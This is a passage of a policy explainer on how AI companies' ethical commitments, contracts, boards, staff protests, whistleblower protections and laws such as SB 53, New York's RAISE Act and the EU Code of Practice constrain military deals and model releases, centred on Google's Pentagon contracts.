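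Critics objected to the new wording of Google's principles and to how easily the company had changed them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). Human Rights Watch argues in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law if a company can drop them so suddenly. It wasn't sure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but pointed out that employees could at least cite them. TIME quotes a letter circulated inside Google DeepMind in 2024 in which staff did so, arguing that military work went against the company's stated principles.

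### What Google has sold to the Pentagon since

In July 2025 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes of military AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Gemini and is open to all its personnel. Google added AI agents for unclassified work in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026).

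On 27 April 2026 Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks, for "any lawful government purpose". *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reports that earlier that month Google had proposed language to keep Gemini out of domestic surveillance and out of autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. The final terms were much weaker. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that under the contract the system "is not intended for" such uses, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

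Google defended the deal as access to its commercial models, with no custom work, in a statement in The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*. Its reviewers have distinguished general tools from custom systems since 2018, which may explain why the company left the drone contest in February but signed this contract in April. The distinction is less convincing when a customer can turn a general model into a targeting assistant by writing instructions in English.

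### Published promises

A published promise works because staff, journalists and customers can quote it against the company. Only the company can withdraw the promise, and it can do so within an afternoon.

A promise that executives sign personally is a little harder to drop, because nobody can edit it on their behalf. In 2018 DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind over Google's Pentagon contract, thinks the contract appears to break that pledge. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he argues that the people who signed should either explain how they can stay, renounce the pledge or leave. Google could reply that its contract describes autonomous weapons without human oversight as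 an unintended use. Nobody has the job of deciding whether the contract breaks the pledge, and the only penalty for a breach is embarrassment.

A company could make its promises more durable, without giving up much, by announcing any change some months before it takes effect and signing no agreements in the meantime that depend on it. Google's new principles were already in place when its staff and critics learned of them.

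### Contract terms

A commitment in a contract is stronger than one on a web page because the other side can sue. But both sides can agree to amend the contract, and its force depends on the wording. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" carries no legal weight. Ignoring those words would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon wouldn't be breaching the contract. Bullock thought OpenAI's deal seemed to include a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the text and other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

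Anthropic insisted on firm limits, kept them, and lost the Pentagon as a customer. By September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Even a firm clause is of little use to a developer that can't tell when the customer breaks it. Most of Google's staff can't see what Gemini is doing on a classified network. An inspector with a security clearance could check, or the military could keep logs for a later audit. Turner had drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms before Google signed, and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. Turner never heard back from them.

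A contract also stops working when nobody outside the company is left to enforce it. Hassabis has said that Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, but after the sale, the people with the best reason to enforce that term worked for Google.

### Boards, charters and founders' shares

Some companies give people who don't depend on sales the power to refuse projects. The main example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has obtained two delays. OpenAI can't quietly take away the committee's authority, but that authority covers safety and security, which may not include the choice of customers, the issue on which Google's promise failed.

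A public benefit charter protects directors who want to refuse a project, but it puts little pressure on other directors to refuse. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the company's stated purpose, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A wrongly refused loan applicant cannot sue on this ground. Shareholders can also vote to remove the purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI, formerly a Nevada benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024, more than a year before the public found out.

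Anthropic has added two more layers, and it kept both when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On nearly every other question, one special share carries 50.1% of the votes. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which won't reduce their voting power. The special share loses its voting power if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though Anthropic can amend it.

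This arrangement should protect a refusal from ordinary investors. An investor who buys Anthropic's shares because of a large military contract can't vote out the directors who turn the next one down. The arrangement offers much less protection if the founders change their minds, and the trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes in Google's parent company, so they could have kept the weapons pledge against the wishes of every other shareholder. The special share gives Anthropic's founders the same freedom, but it is too new for anyone to know how they will use it.

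### Letters and resignations

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and the company let the contract lapse. The staff changed what Google did but did not stop the project. Palantir took over the work, which *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware) describes as a $13 billion programme today.

In April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter against the classified contract, and Google signed the contract the same day. The number of signatories later reached about a thousand. The share of employees who signed fell from nearly 5% in 2018, when Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees, to about 0.5% now that it has about 190,000.

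*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why staff had less influence this time. Layoffs have made people more cautious. A former employee who resigned over Maven says Google afterwards shut many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that people had used to organise. Google also never announced the new contract to its staff, so some didn't know there was anything to oppose. All but one of its main rivals had accepted similar terms, and that one was in court with the government.

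Pressure did have some effect at OpenAI. After the company made its own deal with the Pentagon in February, some staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the contract. This suggests that a protest can improve the terms of a deal it can't stop, particularly when customers join in.

Several people have left Google over its military work. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that Turner and a director resigned in June. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October. In response, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles and gives staff ways to raise concerns, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

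When an employee resigns after the company has signed a contract, the company loses an employee and the remaining objectors lose an ally. Threatening to resign before the signing is more effective, if the person is hard to replace. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal this way. Because the contract has no binding limits, he guesses that Dean never made the threat, but he doesn't know what Dean told management in private. Dean did sign a court brief in support of Anthropic. Staff often answer that they can do more good by staying. Turner's reply is hard to dismiss. He asks when their influence would produce a binding clause if it didn't produce one in this contract. Their influence may have prevented something worse, but nobody outside the company could verify that.

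### The right to decline an assignment

Companies can also let individual employees refuse. In 2018, while defending its military work, Microsoft told staff that it would support people who wanted to move to a different project. This respects the employee's conscience and places little burden on the company. But it doesn't stop the project, and it leaves the work to colleagues who don't object to it and may be the least likely to notice a problem.

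American law gives employees only a narrow right to refuse work. Most work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for refusing lawful work. But employers must accommodate religious beliefs, which can include moral convictions held just as strongly, unless doing so would be a substantial burden. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that a Jehovah's Witness was entitled to unemployment benefits after he quit because his employer had moved him to a department that made tank turrets. His refusal did not stop the factory from making them.

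The right also works poorly for general-purpose models. Project Maven was a separate project with its own code, so an engineer could refuse to join it. But an engineer who makes Gemini better at reading maps improves it for both delivery drivers and the Pentagon, and no transfer within the Gemini team would change that. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that improvements he had pushed for might now help to harm people.

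DeepMind's staff in Britain began seeking a union in May, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) recounts an interview in which Liguori says she now thinks the staff should have gone on strike. British law protects strikes about working conditions and the allocation of work, so it might not protect a strike over who may buy Gemini. It would more easily cover a strike for the right to decline military assignments.

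### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary of employees' reports with the names removed.

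The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, which leaves out most engineers and all sales staff. It also doesn't cover talking to the press. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Liguori spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract and said colleagues were afraid of retaliation. Google says it has strict rules against retaliation.

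SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so this part of the law would not help a DeepMind employee who believed the Pentagon was using Gemini lawfully but horribly. It also would not help someone at a smaller company who was worried about an unfair credit model.

### What the law requires before a company goes ahead

Three sets of rules now deal directly with the decision to release a powerful model.

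| Rules | Main duty | Must the company ever stop? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Only if its own framework requires it to |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework, and a report before each release | Apparently not, although the version first signed included such a duty |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Decide whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding | Yes, if the company signed the code and finds the risks unacceptable |

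The full duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must explain how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public can't see these summaries.

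SB 53 thus makes a voluntary promise enforceable as long as it stays in the company's framework. For example, OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. If it deployed one anyway, California could seek a penalty. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a three-month delay.

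This kind of law also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to keep their stronger promises in a separate document, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework too. Separating the stronger promises probably makes them harder for a regulator to enforce, although SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

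New York went further at first. The original RAISE Act, quoted by JD Supra, banned releasing a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have decided what was unreasonable, whatever the company thought. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a lawyer calls that duty "fundamentally different" from describing risks. In 2026 the legislature repealed the article that contained the ban and replaced it with one closer to California's law. Lawyers' summaries of the new article focus on disclosure, and the ban appears to be gone. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new state office will be able to write detailed rules. New York may therefore tighten the requirements later.

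The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a duty to stop. It spells out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it meets them. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show that it meets the same legal duties another way. The code is weakened by letting each company write its own criteria, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or recall a model.

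The AI Act is firmer about uses and bans some outright. Companies may not sell systems that read emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and they may not build face databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A review body in Europe no longer has to weigh those cases. But the act doesn't apply to military uses.

### The US government and the auditors

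No US law in 2026 required government approval for a model's release, but the government stopped some releases anyway. An executive order in June proposed that developers voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the testing framework.

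Officials can therefore overrule a company that wants to go ahead, which no outside ethics committee can do. But a secret standard doesn't help anyone judge whether a company should have stopped on its own, and the same government had punished Anthropic for a refusal only months earlier. A review body can't assume that the government will share its reasons for caution.

The White House has also asked for outside auditors. Under a voluntary accord from September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire them and to form internal safety teams (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before it's clear what the audits should measure. Each company also hires its own auditor, which creates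 a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but licences, public standards and the threat of lawsuits help to manage it, and AI auditors have little of this so far.

### Fixed promises or room for judgement

A fixed promise is most useful when the company is tempted to break it. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of giving way each time it reconsiders a promise. If it reconsiders for each of ten large contracts a year, the promise has about a 35% chance of surviving the year. If it reconsiders only once, the chance is 90%. Outsiders can also spot a broken rule much more easily than poor judgement.

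Some promises turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic decided about its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Williams and Freund suggest smaller promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for safety work, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability.

It's probably better for a company to settle in advance the things that new evidence is unlikely to change. It can decide now not to build weapons that choose their own targets, and it can set who has to approve an exception and how long it will wait before changing the rule. It can't sensibly choose today the test score that will mark a model as dangerous in 2028. It needs discretion on questions like that, and should write down its reasons when it decides so that others can check them later.

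### What an outsider should ask to see

Google and Microsoft have published totals for their reviews, but it's hard to tell from totals how the reviewers decide. A journalist, investor or regulator could ask for the following. A company that can't name its customers could show the files to an auditor and publish the counts.

1. **Reviews and their results.** Ask how many projects the reviewers approved, approved with conditions, postponed and refused, by type of project and by stage. Include those that teams withdrew before a decision, since the refusal rate misses them.
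2. **Reasons.** Each refusal should have a reason specific enough to predict the next similar case. "Did not align with our principles" isn't one.
3. **Overrides.** Ask how often management went ahead against the reviewers' advice, who made the decision and what they wrote at the time. If there were none, ask how often the reviewers disagreed with management at all. They may have learned not to.
4. **Reversals.** The company should list every refusal, condition and published promise that it has dropped, with the date and the new evidence. Compare the dates with its contracts and its rivals' launches.
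5. **Conditions.** Find out whether anyone checked, six months or a year later, that the project team had done what it agreed to do.
6. **Projects that skipped review.** Compare the list of launches and large contracts with the list of reviews. An auditor can do this with a sample. If one project in 20 went around the reviewers, 60 projects chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
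7. **The contract itself.** Look for "shall not" rather than "is not intended for", for a right to inspect, and for what happens after a breach.
8. **Control over the rules.** Ask who can rewrite the principles, remove a reviewer or cut the review budget, and how much notice they have to give.
9. **Limits on the checker.** An auditor should disclose who chose and paid it, which records it asked for and didn't get, and whether the company could edit its findings.
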